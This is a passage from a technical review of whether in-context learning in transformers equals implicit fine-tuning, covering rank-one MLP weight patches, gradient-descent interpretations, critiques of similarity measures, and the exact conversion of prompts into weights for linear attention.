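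Smaller shifts can also fail. In the two-dimensional example, the MLP branch has to return $(2.114, 0.701)$, which has a length of about 2.23, but a two-entry vector with a root mean square of one always has a length of about 1.41. Changing the earlier matrices can rotate the output but can't lengthen it. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real architecture has this design, so the failure limits the theorem without excluding any model in use.

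### Testing the formulas on small transformers

Dherin and colleagues checked their multi-layer formula on a 10-layer transformer with 8 attention heads and 32-dimensional vectors, which they had trained on linear regression. Each prompt contains 100 two-dimensional inputs $x_i$ with their values $\omega^T x_i$, for some randomly chosen $\omega$, and a new input whose value the network has to predict. The researchers ran the network once with the examples and once without them but with patched weights and biases in all layers. Over 100 test tasks, the outputs of the intermediate blocks agreed to about $10^{-6}$, roughly the rounding error expected in 32-bit arithmetic.

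Innocenti and Achour tested a 5-layer transformer on the same kind of task, with sequences of 51 positions. They compared the original and patched outputs for every block and every position, at several stages of training, and reported an excellent match across random seeds. When they added layer normalisation, they found it harder to train a network that solved new regression tasks well. This doesn't affect the check, because the equality holds for any weights, however poorly trained.

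### Testing the formulas on Gemma and Falcon

Goldwaser and colleagues moved to language models people actually use: the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters for text, the 4-billion-parameter version for images, and Falcon-7B for text. Their main prompt asks for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Four others ask for

- an explanation of a software bug for a medieval peasant,
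- a 20-word text on the meaning of life without the letter "e",
- a haiku about three siblings,
- a rhyming couplet about absorbing a prompt into MLP weights.

For each token of the answer, the researchers computed new patches that absorbed the prompt and all earlier answer tokens. They then compared the patched model's prediction with that of the original model, which still had the full text. They checked whether both models ranked the same token first. They also measured the largest difference between the logits (the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities) and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If the top tokens differed, the researchers recorded the mismatch and continued both models with the original model's top token.

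With 32-bit numbers (float32), the patched Gemma model always chose the same token as the original, and both distances stayed close to zero. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In that format, agreement fell to 87.5%. Falcon matched perfectly in both formats. Its blocks have no normalisation after the MLP, so its patch avoids the division by $h$ that causes the errors in Gemma.

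The patched model chose the same token as the original model 87.5% of the time. After each mismatch, the researchers restored the original model's choice, so one wrong token could not lead to a different continuation. The match rate would have been lower if the patched model had written freely, because it picked a different token one time in eight and its text would soon have diverged from the original's.

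To make the Gemma patch more stable, Goldwaser and colleagues use $W_{\text{down}}$ to make most of the change that the first version made through $m$. They choose the input to the final RMSNorm that brings the scaled output as close as possible to the target $m \odot h + \delta$, while keeping the root mean square of that input unchanged. A rank-one patch makes $W_{\text{down}}$ produce this input, and a change to $m$ corrects the remaining error. In the example above, the new $h$ would be about $(1.34, 0.45)$, which points in the direction of the target $(2.114, 0.701)$. Both entries of the scale then have to grow only from 1 to about 1.57, whereas the first method used a value of 701. When the entries of $m$ differ, the best input depends on one unknown number, which can be found with a simple numerical search.

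This stabilised update brought the agreement in bfloat16 back to 100%. A simpler variant performed about as well but required much larger changes to the weights. Goldwaser and colleagues prefer to change matrices where possible, and the stabilised update fits that preference. A new scale $m$ alters the MLP's output for every input, whereas a rank-one patch affects an input only to the extent that the input overlaps with one direction. Mazzawi and colleagues go further and leave $m$ unchanged in their reusable patches.

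The theorem already has a proof, so comparing the two models checks the algebra and the code rather than providing experimental evidence for the theorem. A clear mismatch in float32 would have pointed to a mistake in either. The runs also show how much rounding matters, which the proof does not cover.

Five text prompts are enough to find an algebraic mistake, which would show up with almost any prompt, but they provide little evidence about numerical stability. All five are short, and how often $h$ has entries close to zero may depend on the text, the context length and the model. When an entry of $h$ is exactly zero, the code divides by one instead, so the patch is not exact at that entry. Relying on the patches for a long document in a low-precision format would require further tests.

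### Putting the whole context into the last layers

To put the whole context into the final block, one runs the lower blocks without the context or any patches. The formulas stay the same, but $v_C - v$ now includes everything the context would have contributed in the lower blocks, because the vector that arrives at the final block is different too.

Goldwaser and colleagues tried this in an appendix by varying the first layer they patched. Patching only the final layer caused numerical problems and reduced agreement with the original model, but accuracy fell very little when they could adjust a few layers.

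They also measured the size of the stabilised updates. As they patched fewer layers, the changes to the matrices shrank, but the changes to the scale vectors, which were several orders of magnitude larger, grew. Starting at an early layer gave the smallest total update, which is one reason they spread the patch over the whole model.

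## Whether the sequence of updates is gradient descent

Adding a context to a prompt token by token changes the token patch at each step, and the patched MLP weights move through a sequence of values, as weights do when a model trains on one example after another. Dherin and colleagues argue that the two processes are alike and that in-context learning follows an implicit form of gradient descent. Their argument builds on an older claim about attention.

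### Attention rewritten as training

Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding outer products. For each training input $x_i$ it adds $e_i x_i^T$, where the error signal $e_i$ is the direction in which the layer's output should move to reduce the loss, scaled by the learning rate. After training, the layer maps a new input $q$ to

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^T\Big)q = W_0 q + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^T q).$$

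The last sum is linear attention. It weights each error signal by the dot product of $q$ with the corresponding training input, so the inputs act as keys and the error signals as values. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) state this for every linear layer trained by gradient descent. They credit the mathematics to Aizerman and colleagues (1964).

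Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, apply the identity in the other direction. They start from attention without softmax, written as a weight matrix, where the examples in the prompt add a sum of outer products to the matrix the head would apply without them. They call the value vectors "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

However, a sum of outer products does not have to come from gradient descent. In training, $e_i$ depends on the layer's error on example $i$ and is zero when there is no error. The attention formula does not connect a value vector to an error.

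In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues constructed weights with which one layer of linear attention changes the prediction exactly as one gradient step on a linear model would. Each context token holds an input $x_i$ and its target $y_i$, and the query token holds a new input and an empty slot for the prediction. They also showed that a gradient step can be applied to the data instead of the weights. Subtracting the model's new predictions from the targets leaves the same errors as updating the model, so a second layer can take the next step. When they trained linear transformers on regression problems, the trained models closely resembled the constructed ones.

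### One update for each context token

The sequence that Dherin and colleagues describe does not require linear attention. Let $v_i$ be the vector that reaches the MLP at the query token when only the first $i$ context tokens are present, so that $v_0$ is the vector without any context. The token patch for these $i$ tokens gives the weights

$$W_i = W_0 + \frac{W_0(v_i - v_0)\,v_0^T}{|v_0|^2},$$

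and the next context token changes them by

$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0(v_{i+1} - v_i)\,v_0^T}{|v_0|^2}.$$

Their Proposition 2.6 rewrites this change as a gradient step, $W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i)$, with

$$h = \frac{1}{|v_0|^2},\qquad L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^T W),\qquad \Delta_i = W_0(v_i - v_{i+1})\,v_0^T.$$

The trace is the sum of each entry of $\Delta_i$ times the corresponding entry of $W$. The loss $L_i$ is therefore linear in $W$, and its gradient is $\Delta_i$ for every $W$.

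The sequence of updates has the form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch, with context tokens in place of training examples. But the paper acknowledges in Remark 2.7 that any sequence that changes by addition can take this form. Suppose a number goes from 5 to 3 and then to 8. With a step size of one, the first change is a gradient step on the loss $2w$, and the second is a gradient step on the loss $-5w$. These losses are chosen to fit updates that are already known, whereas in training the loss determines the updates. A non-zero linear loss also has no minimum for the steps to approach. The proposition holds even for prompts that contain no task and for networks with random weights.

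Each update measures the marginal effect of one more token on the vector that reaches the MLP, and it is zero if the token has no effect. This could help researchers see which parts of a prompt matter to a given query. The updates do not describe successive states of a model processing a prompt, because each $v_i$ comes from a separate run with a longer context. With softmax, a new token also takes some attention weight away from earlier tokens, so its update includes the loss of their influence as well as its own contribution.

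The sequence isn't unique either. In an appendix, Dherin and colleagues start from the full prompt and remove tokens from the front, absorbing each one into the weights before removing the next. This gives different intermediate matrices but the same final output for the query.

The gradient form alone proves very little, so the case for learning depends on a construction in which the losses are those of a real regression problem and on an experimental comparison with fine-tuning.

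### A worked case with linear attention

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit $y = 2x$, and a query of 3. A linear model predicts $wx$, and its loss is half the sum of the squared errors. At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-(1\times 2 + 2\times 4) = -10$. One step of size 0.1 therefore moves the weight to 1.0 and the prediction for the query to 3.0, halfway to the true value of 6. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, which with the same step size would give a weight of 0.5 and a prediction of 1.5.)

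The attention layer that Dherin and colleagues construct gives the same answer. Its tokens are the vectors (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0), with a zero in the query's empty slot. The value vectors are the tokens themselves. The key vector of a context token is $(-0.1\,x_i,\ 0)$ and the query vector is (3, 0), so the two scores are −0.3 and −0.6. Adding the weighted values to the query token's own vector gives

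$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} - 0.3\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} - 0.6\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5\\-3.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The MLP consists only of the matrix $W_0 = (0,\ -1)$, whose first entry is the linear model's starting weight. It returns $0\times 1.5 + (-1)\times(-3.0) = 3.0$.

The token patches follow from the general formula. Without context, the MLP receives (3, 0), which has a squared length of 9. The first pair alone raises the output by 0.6, so its patch is $0.6\times(3, 0)/9 = (0.2,\ 0)$. Both pairs together raise the output by 3.0, so their patch is $3.0\times(3, 0)/9 = (1.0,\ 0)$. The MLP weights thus go from (0, −1) to (0.2, −1) and then to (1.0, −1). The first entry increases by 0.2 and then by 0.8, which are the two pairs' contributions to the gradient step, $0.1\times 1\times 2$ and $0.1\times 2\times 4$, so in this layer the updates reduce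 a meaningful loss.

Even so, the patches differ from stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD would compute the second update at the new weight of 0.2, where the error on the second pair is 3.6 instead of 4, and would arrive at 0.92. The patches compute both contributions at the starting weight, so their sum is a single step of full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at once. Dherin and colleagues state their result in this form. In this layer, a longer prompt adds terms to this single step rather than more steps.

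If the tokens are removed from the front instead, the weights change from (0, −1) to (0.12, −1.16) and then to (1.0, −1.16). The prediction for the query is again 3.0, but the intermediate weights and the final matrix are different.

The agreement with gradient descent depends on weights chosen to produce it. The minus sign in the keys, the −1 in the MLP and the empty slot in the query token together turn a weighted sum of tokens into a sum of prediction errors. With other weights the patches still exist, but they are generally unrelated to squared error. Dherin and colleagues therefore call the result an existence proof, which shows that a model can implement gradient descent.

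Training can lead to such weights in at least one setting. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that when a single layer of linear attention is trained on linear regression prompts, the layer with the lowest possible training loss implements one gradient step on a linear model, with some learning rate. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks with softmax attention trained on ordinary text.

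Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that language models learn to predict the next word and never train on long series of pairs from one regression problem. They add that real weights look very different from the ones von Oswald and colleagues constructed. At the vector width of LLaMA-7B, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

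The objection about training is stronger than the one about zeros, because rotating all the token vectors and adjusting the matrices to match removes nearly all the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Shen and colleagues also note that the original construction divides by the number of examples, so its fixed weights would have to contain that number in advance. The worked case avoids this problem by summing the errors.

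### Comparison with fine-tuning on regression

Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit updates with real ones in a single-block transformer with softmax attention. They had trained it to solve regression problems with two input features, using examples in the prompt. For each new problem, they computed the patch for the first $i$ examples, for increasing $i$. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP matrix on the same examples, one at a time, by SGD with a tuned learning rate.

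Test loss fell similarly in both cases. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the implicit and explicit updates and describe the two as highly aligned.

The similar loss curves are weak evidence of gradient descent, because the network was trained to predict better as the prompt grows. Any competent method for linear regression would produce a falling curve, whether or not it used gradients. The alignment is more informative, since two updates can reduce the loss equally well and still point in different directions. However, the paper doesn't report the alignment for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of it comes from training rather than the architecture. The experiment also used only one block, two features and one family of tasks, a much simpler setting than a language model.

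In a related experiment, Dherin and colleagues measured the size of each successive update. With attention, the updates shrank towards zero as the prompt grew. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the updates stayed unstable, which they suggest explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. The shrinking resembles a learning process that converges, but softmax alone could produce it. Softmax weights sum to one, so if the scores are similar, the hundredth example receives only about a hundredth of the total weight.

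### Similarity scores in GPT models

Dai and colleagues had already made such a comparison on pretrained GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six classification datasets, most of them about the sentiment or style of short texts. For each dataset, they compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples. To keep the two conditions similar, they fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, and trained on each example once, in the order of the prompt.

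In-context learning gave the right answer on about 86% of the test cases that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and on 89% in the larger one. This overlap is partly due to the accuracy of in-context learning, since a method that makes few errors is likely to get most of any subset right. On the film-review dataset SST2, the smaller model classified 70.5% of the texts correctly without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. The large gap between the last two figures also shows that the two procedures behave differently.

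They also compared the model's internal activations. For each layer, they computed the cosine between the changes that the prompt and fine-tuning each caused in the attention output at the last token. The cosine averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, against roughly zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also made the attention weights on the tokens of the test text more similar to those of in-context learning, raising the average cosine in the smaller model from 0.34 to 0.44.

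Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated these measurements on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with both. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and suppose that the prompt adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds another, $r'$. Let $r$ and $r'$ be at right angles to each other and to $z$, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. The two changes then have a cosine of zero. But $z + r$ is twice as long as $z$, so after scaling the first change becomes

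$$\frac{z + r}{2|z|} - \frac{z}{|z|} = \frac{r - z}{2|z|},$$

and the second becomes $(r' - z)/2|z|$. Both now contain $-z$, and their cosine is 1/4. Without the scaling, the average score across the six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The comparison of attention weights had a different flaw. It used the weights themselves, which can be similar because neither procedure changes them much. When Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the weights instead, the average similarity fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

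They then applied the corrected measures to a model with the same architecture and no training at all. Such a model cannot learn in context, so any similarity must come from the architecture or from the measure. They report these scores for five of the datasets:

| Cosine between the changes in | Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
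| Attention outputs | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model scores at least as high as the trained one on four of the five datasets. This removes most of the measure's support for implicit fine-tuning. For attention weights, the trained model scores clearly higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on SST2 and Subj. The paper's general statement that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones is therefore too broad. Some similarity in how the two procedures shift attention may come from training.

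Deutch and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection. During in-context learning, a layer's activations can depend only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer's weights also depends on the layers above it, because the error signal travels down from the output. A forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) therefore cannot directly carry out ordinary fine-tuning of the model's own weights.

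To test whether this matters, they designed a variant in which each layer predicts the next word itself and updates its weights using only the error in that prediction. This raised the average cosine for changes in attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and for changes in attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336, but both remain low. The variant also produces larger gradients, which they could not rule out as the cause of the improvement.

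### Outputs and example order in LLaMA

Shen and colleagues compared the model's predictions rather than its activations. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples from four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. They tried the value matrix alone because earlier work had suggested that it might contain a small model inside the transformer. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most probable next tokens two versions of the model shared.

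They found that in-context learning and fine-tuning differed on all their measures. The model's outputs for two orderings of the same examples agreed more with each other than either did with a fine-tuned model's outputs. In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster with more examples. On the news dataset AGNews, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512, which they describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. The gap was similar in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

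Their other argument is that if in-context learning and gradient descent were the same algorithm, they would be equally sensitive to the order of the examples. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, and that Dai and colleagues had used this version. But Shen and colleagues also tested SGD and Adam, another common training method, and found that in-context learning was much more sensitive than all three methods across ten orders of eight AGNews examples.

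These results count against the idea that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it thoroughly on the examples, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that it amounts to a few gradient steps. Shen and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes over the examples and measured sensitivity to their order every 20 passes, whereas the theoretical constructions take one step per layer and Dai and colleagues made a single pass. Repeated passes reduce the influence of order, and the fine-tuned models did become less sensitive to it as training continued.

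The overlap in predicted tokens has a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues found that most pairs of models fine-tuned by gradient descent with different learning rates or training lengths also had little overlap with each other. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that in-context learning differs from gradient descent.

In the worked case, swapping the two pairs leaves the final weight at 1.0, so the layer in that case cannot reproduce the order effects of a real language model. The exact token patches do reproduce them, because each patch comes from a run with the examples in their actual order. But since these patches can match any behaviour of the model, their existence is no evidence for gradient descent.

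### Where the dispute stands

Much of the disagreement comes from two different uses of "gradient descent", as Deutch and colleagues point out. In the regression work, the steps train a small model, such as a single linear function, that the transformer represents in its computation. For Dai and colleagues, the steps change the transformer itself, as fine-tuning does. Proofs about the small model don't support the claim about the transformer. Even if a language model ran gradient descent on a small internal model, fine-tuning would change different weights in a different way, and the two need not share a mechanism.

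Research on the small-model version has moved beyond linear attention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, where a kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Deutch and colleagues summarise an earlier version, in which each step corrects the prediction for a new input using the errors on the examples, with each error weighted by how similar its example is to the new input.

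Both Shen and colleagues and Deutch and colleagues leave open the possibility that pretrained language models show a weaker correspondence than the one tested. Their experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and mostly short classification tasks, so they don't settle the question for larger models or longer prompts. The 2026 revision by Dherin and colleagues cites both critiques, but its own comparison with fine-tuning uses the one-block regression network. Goldwaser and colleagues tested pretrained models only for whether the outputs match, not whether the updates follow the gradient of a meaningful loss.

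## What an exact rewriting proves about mechanism

In the first version of their paper, Dherin and colleagues wrote that attention followed by an MLP performs "a sort of implicit fine-tuning" of the MLP's weights. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise conclude that language models "implicitly fine-tune themselves on their context". Their theorems establish something narrower, namely equal output for one query token. Getting from there to a claim about how prompting works takes several more premises:

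1. For any context and query token, some change to the MLP's weights reproduces the context's effect.
2. The existence of this change helps to explain why language models can learn in context.
3. When a model reads a prompt, its forward pass makes this change, or does something that amounts to making it.
4. The change belongs in the MLP's weights and not somewhere else in the model.
5. The change resembles the one that fine-tuning on the same text would make.

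If all five premises were true, it would be fair to call prompting implicit fine-tuning. The equivalence is proven when the non-zero conditions hold. The comparisons with gradient descent have so far given little support for the resemblance to fine-tuning in pretrained models. The other premises also have problems.

### Patches for networks that cannot learn in context

Dherin and colleagues state in the latest version of their paper that their formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. If such a network is given the translation examples, its attention mixes the value vectors of "mer" and "pain" arbitrarily, and the network outputs nonsense. It still has an exact patch, which makes it produce the same output without the examples.

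An explanation of in-context learning should identify something that differs between a model that can do it and a model that can't. Both have a patch for every prompt, but the patches differ in content. In a capable model, $W\delta$ pushes the MLP towards "lait" because training has shaped attention to deliver a useful vector, so an explanation would have to start with what attention delivers.

Dherin and colleagues summarise a dispute about trained models that raises the same problem. Some researchers think that examples in a prompt only help a model retrieve abilities it acquired in pretraining. They cite experiments in which replacing the examples' labels with random ones did not dramatically reduce performance. Others found that larger models do learn from switched labels. A patch exists in either case, so the theorem can't show whether the model has learned anything from the prompt.

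The theorem doesn't require attention either. A layer that ignores the wording of the context and adds a vector that depends only on the context's length also has an exact rank-one patch. Because the theorem is this general, Dherin and colleagues suggested in 2025 that in-context learning has less to do with the internals of attention than with the ability of ordinary neural networks to turn a change in their input into a change in their weights. But that ability comes from the first matrix multiplication alone, so every network that begins with one has it.

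This is easy to see in one dimension, where the blogger kosti works out that the patch is the weight times the relative change in the input. If a context raises the input by 50%, the patched weight is 50% larger. Kosti calls this case, though not the theorem itself, "a bit trivial".

Innocenti (2025), in *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, also found the derivation "remarkably simple", but thought the result goes a long way towards explaining in-context learning. The objection to the theorem is that it rules out so little, not that its proof is short.

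Goldwaser and colleagues reply that exact patches are not always possible, so the theorem does exclude something. The proof fails for a block that ends with an RMSNorm whose scale is fixed. But that exception depends on whether the block's last step can lengthen a vector, and nothing in the proof suggests that such a block would be worse at in-context learning. A random network has exact patches but can't learn in context, and a trained model made of fixed-scale blocks might learn in context even when no exact patch exists.

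Their other reply is that the updates "are not merely algebraic rearrangements", because they can be written as steps of gradient descent. This adds little, since Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way.

### The comparison with a recurrent network

Showing that patches differ between kinds of network in ways that matter for learning would better answer the objection that the result is too general. The 2025 version had already suggested that some layers may produce more useful weight changes than others. Dherin and colleagues later tested this by replacing attention with a standard recurrent layer. The recurrent layer's vectors had 64 entries, and the MLP after it had 128 hidden units. They trained this network for 10,000 steps on the same kind of regression problem, with two input features.

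The patch formula also worked for the recurrent network, which made the same predictions from the patched weights as it had from the examples. But the recurrent network's successive updates stayed unstable when averaged over 100 trials, whereas the attention network's shrank towards zero.

This only partly answers the objection. The sequence of weight updates carries information about the layer that produced it, so it can distinguish two networks covered by the same theorem. But each update measures how one more example changes the vector that reaches the MLP, so an experimenter could see the same difference by comparing those vectors directly.

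The updates can also settle in a layer that learns nothing, since averaging alone makes them shrink. They don't settle in a layer that keeps a running summary made of 90% of the old summary and 10% of the newest example, because the hundredth example moves that summary a tenth of the way toward itself, just as the tenth did. Neither layer learns how the outputs depend on the inputs. Innocenti expected the updates to shrink for a similarly general reason, which is that one more token should change the output less as the context gets longer.

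The experiment compares one attention network with one recurrent network, which differ in many ways besides their ability to learn in context. Repeating the measurement on an untrained attention layer would show how much of the settling comes from training. Testing several architectures that vary in how well they learn in context would also help. Griffin, a family of models that combine recurrence with attention to nearby tokens, would be a natural intermediate case, and Dherin and colleagues note that their theorem covers it.

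### What has to happen before the patch exists

Computing a patch requires running the model with the context, so the patch is available only after attention has processed that context. The patch records what attention passed to the MLP, but not how attention produced it. If the examples pair English words with French ones, for instance, the patch does not show how the model identified that pattern.

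Fine-tuning on "sea → mer" and "bread → pain" ends before anyone types "milk", and the new weights then apply to every later prompt. But we can compute the token patch for "milk →" only after the model has processed "milk →" together with the examples.

Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit and counterfactual, and acknowledge that the hardware never runs the altered weights. They also compare it with other reformulations that researchers use for analysis, which seems fair. A Fourier transform can write any sound as a sum of sine waves, whether it comes from a violin or a slammed door. The fact that such a sum exists is therefore no evidence about the source, but the particular waves can help to identify it. Similarly, the patches for particular prompts may be worth studying even if the model never computes them.

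Goldwaser and colleagues write that proving a context can be compressed into weights does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm when it processes a prompt. So neither group defends the premise that the forward pass makes this weight update.

The original paper's wording has also become more cautious, though not everywhere. The July 2025 abstract says the mechanism "may be the reason" that language models can learn in context, while the June 2026 version says it "may help explain" this ability. But an appendix to the later version still describes the rank-one updates as "the mechanism by which transformers implement in-context learning". The theorem does not support that claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the update being counterfactual.

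### Whether the change belongs in the MLP

Changes to other parameters can reproduce the same effect. For one query token, adding a bias at the end of each block would produce it, and in theory so would changing the final layer alone. Even within the MLP's first matrix, the patch is not unique in this case, as kosti also notes.

Earlier work on linear attention put the context into extra bias terms in the attention layer and proved that an exact conversion is impossible without such additions. Dherin and colleagues' patch needs no change to the architecture, so they suggest that the MLP is a natural place to store what the context contributes. The contrast is informative only if both conversions must meet the same requirement, but a token patch has to work for only one query token.

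An exact patch to the MLP's weights doesn't show that the prompt acts through the MLP. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first block's MLP performs exactly the same computation with or without the prompt. The patch still puts the prompt's entire effect on that block into the MLP's weights.

Dherin and colleagues also point to ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model through rank-one updates to its MLP matrices. ROME shows that such updates can change what a model outputs about a fact. But a researcher writes these updates into the weights, where they stay for later prompts, so ROME is not evidence that a prompt works through an update of this kind.

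### Tests for a shared mechanism

If prompting works as fine-tuning does, a single update should stand in for the prompt across many queries, because fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all of them. The queries used to build the update can't serve as evidence for this. Suppose that $n$ queries have linearly independent vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$. There is then always a matrix that satisfies

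$$\Delta W\,v_i = W\delta_i \qquad \text{for every } i,$$

even if the shifts $\delta_i$ are random. With vectors of 4,096 entries, $n$ can be as large as 4,096. The test therefore has to use queries that played no part in building the update.

The two interventions should also depend on the same components. Researchers can check this by ablation, which means disabling part of a model and observing what it can no longer do. They could look for attention heads that the translation prompt needs, then disable the same heads in a copy of the model fine-tuned on the translation pairs. If the copy also loses its ability to translate, that is evidence of a shared mechanism, provided that both models keep unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. This condition is needed because some components are necessary for almost any output.

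An exact token patch can fail this test even though it reproduces the prompted output. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $W$ maps $v = (1, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, and adding the context vector $\delta = (1, 0)$ changes the result to $(2, 2)$. Suppose a single head supplies all of $\delta$ and, for simplicity, contributes nothing when the query token is alone. Disabling this head in the prompted model returns the result to $(1, 2)$, which removes the prompt's effect. Disabling it in the patched model leaves the result at $(2, 2)$, because the patched weights already include the effect of the head's contribution.

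Finally, if prompting and fine-tuning share a mechanism, they should generalise in similar ways. If all the translation examples are nouns, a prompted model and a fine-tuned one might agree on every new noun but differ on verbs, whole sentences or translation from French into English. Fine-tuned models vary with the learning rate and the number of training steps, so a fair comparison requires trying many settings and matching the two models' accuracy on nouns before testing them on anything else. A difference that persisted across all settings would be strong evidence against a shared mechanism. Agreement would be weaker evidence for one, since different mechanisms can generalise alike.

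## Whether one fixed update can replace a prompt

With linear attention, one fixed weight update can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly for every query. Most language models use softmax attention, for which researchers have found only approximate fixed updates. These work well for some prompts but can lose much of their accuracy when the questions are worded differently.

### An exact conversion for linear attention

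Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, convert a prompt into permanent parameters. Linear attention multiplies the query vector by a sum of one outer product per token, and the prompt's tokens contribute a fixed part of this sum. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so nothing that follows the prompt can change the prompt's keys and values. Chen and colleagues save the prompt's part as a new parameter, $b_{KV}$. With $k_j$ for the keys, $u_j$ for the values and $q$ for the query vector,

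$$q^T\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{prompt}} k_j u_j^T + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{query text}} k_j u_j^T\Big) = q^T\Big(b_{KV} + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{query text}} k_j u_j^T\Big).$$

The two sides are equal for every $q$, so the same $b_{KV}$ works for every query. It multiplies the query vector, so it acts like a weight matrix, although Chen and colleagues call it a bias. Its rank is at most the number of tokens in the prompt.

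Since the layer's outputs agree, the next layer receives the same vectors as before and the conversion can be repeated there. The algorithm runs the prompt through the model once and saves the new parameters layer by layer. Some versions of linear attention also divide by a normalising sum, so they need a second saved term for the prompt's share of that sum. Deleting a prompt moves the remaining text to earlier positions. The method therefore assumes that the model encodes the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, and it adjusts $b_{KV}$ for the shift.

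Chen and colleagues tested the conversion on linear-attention models of several sizes, and the outputs agreed up to rounding error. They also trained a 12-layer model on sequences of letters in which certain letters always have the same successor within a sequence. The model predicted the successor correctly 99.95% of the time with a prompt that revealed these pairs, and 2.23% of the time without it. The converted model was correct 99.95% of the time without the prompt.

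The conversion needs the new parameter because changing the existing weights can't reproduce the prompt's effect. For example, a layer might work with single numbers and have weights of one, so that the query, key and value of a token $x$ all equal $x$. A prompt consisting of the token 2 adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the sum of key-value products, and a one-token query $x$ adds $x^2$. The output is $x(4 + x^2)$, which is 5 when $x$ is 1 and 39 when $x$ is 3. Without the prompt, the layer returns $x^3$, and changing its weights can only multiply this by a constant. That constant would have to be 5 for the first query and 39/27, or about 1.44, for the second. A new parameter that adds 4 to the sum gives the right output for both.

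The paper's general argument considers an input of zero. The existing weights then contribute nothing, whatever their values, but the prompt's contribution remains. Real tokens don't have zero vectors, so Chen and colleagues also looked for assumptions about the input that would exclude this case and permit a conversion. They found no workable ones, though they allow that a conversion may be possible in very specific circumstances.

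### What softmax changes

In softmax attention, the weight of a prompt token is proportional to $e^{q\cdot k}$, and the prompt's contribution no longer reduces to one matrix. Take two prompts of two tokens each, with keys 1 and 3 in the first and 2 and 2 in the second, and let every value be 1. In linear attention both contribute $4q$, so saving the number 4 is enough. With softmax, the sums before normalisation are $e^q + e^{3q}$ and $2e^{2q}$. At $q = 1$ these are about 22.8 and 14.8. Since

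$$e^{qk} = 1 + qk + \frac{(qk)^2}{2} + \frac{(qk)^3}{6} + \dots,$$

a summary that is right for every $q$ would have to contain the sum of the keys, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on without end.

A model can avoid the problem by keeping all the prompt's keys and values separately. This is exact, but models already do it when they read a prompt. The stored keys and values, called the KV cache, grow with the length of the text.

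Chen and colleagues instead approximate the exponential by a product of two finite vectors, one computed from the query and one from the key. This makes the prompt's part a fixed sum again but introduces some error. They tested the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Removing the prompt changed the model's logits by 16.56%, and adding the converted parameters reduced the difference to 9.17%. In one example, the prompt gives Bill Gates's birthplace, and the model has to continue "He is the CEO of". The converted model continued with Microsoft, while the unconverted model without the prompt named a cryptocurrency exchange. Chen and colleagues say the approximation may not be good enough for practical use by itself and suggest it as a starting point for fine-tuning.

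### One patch per query or one patch for all

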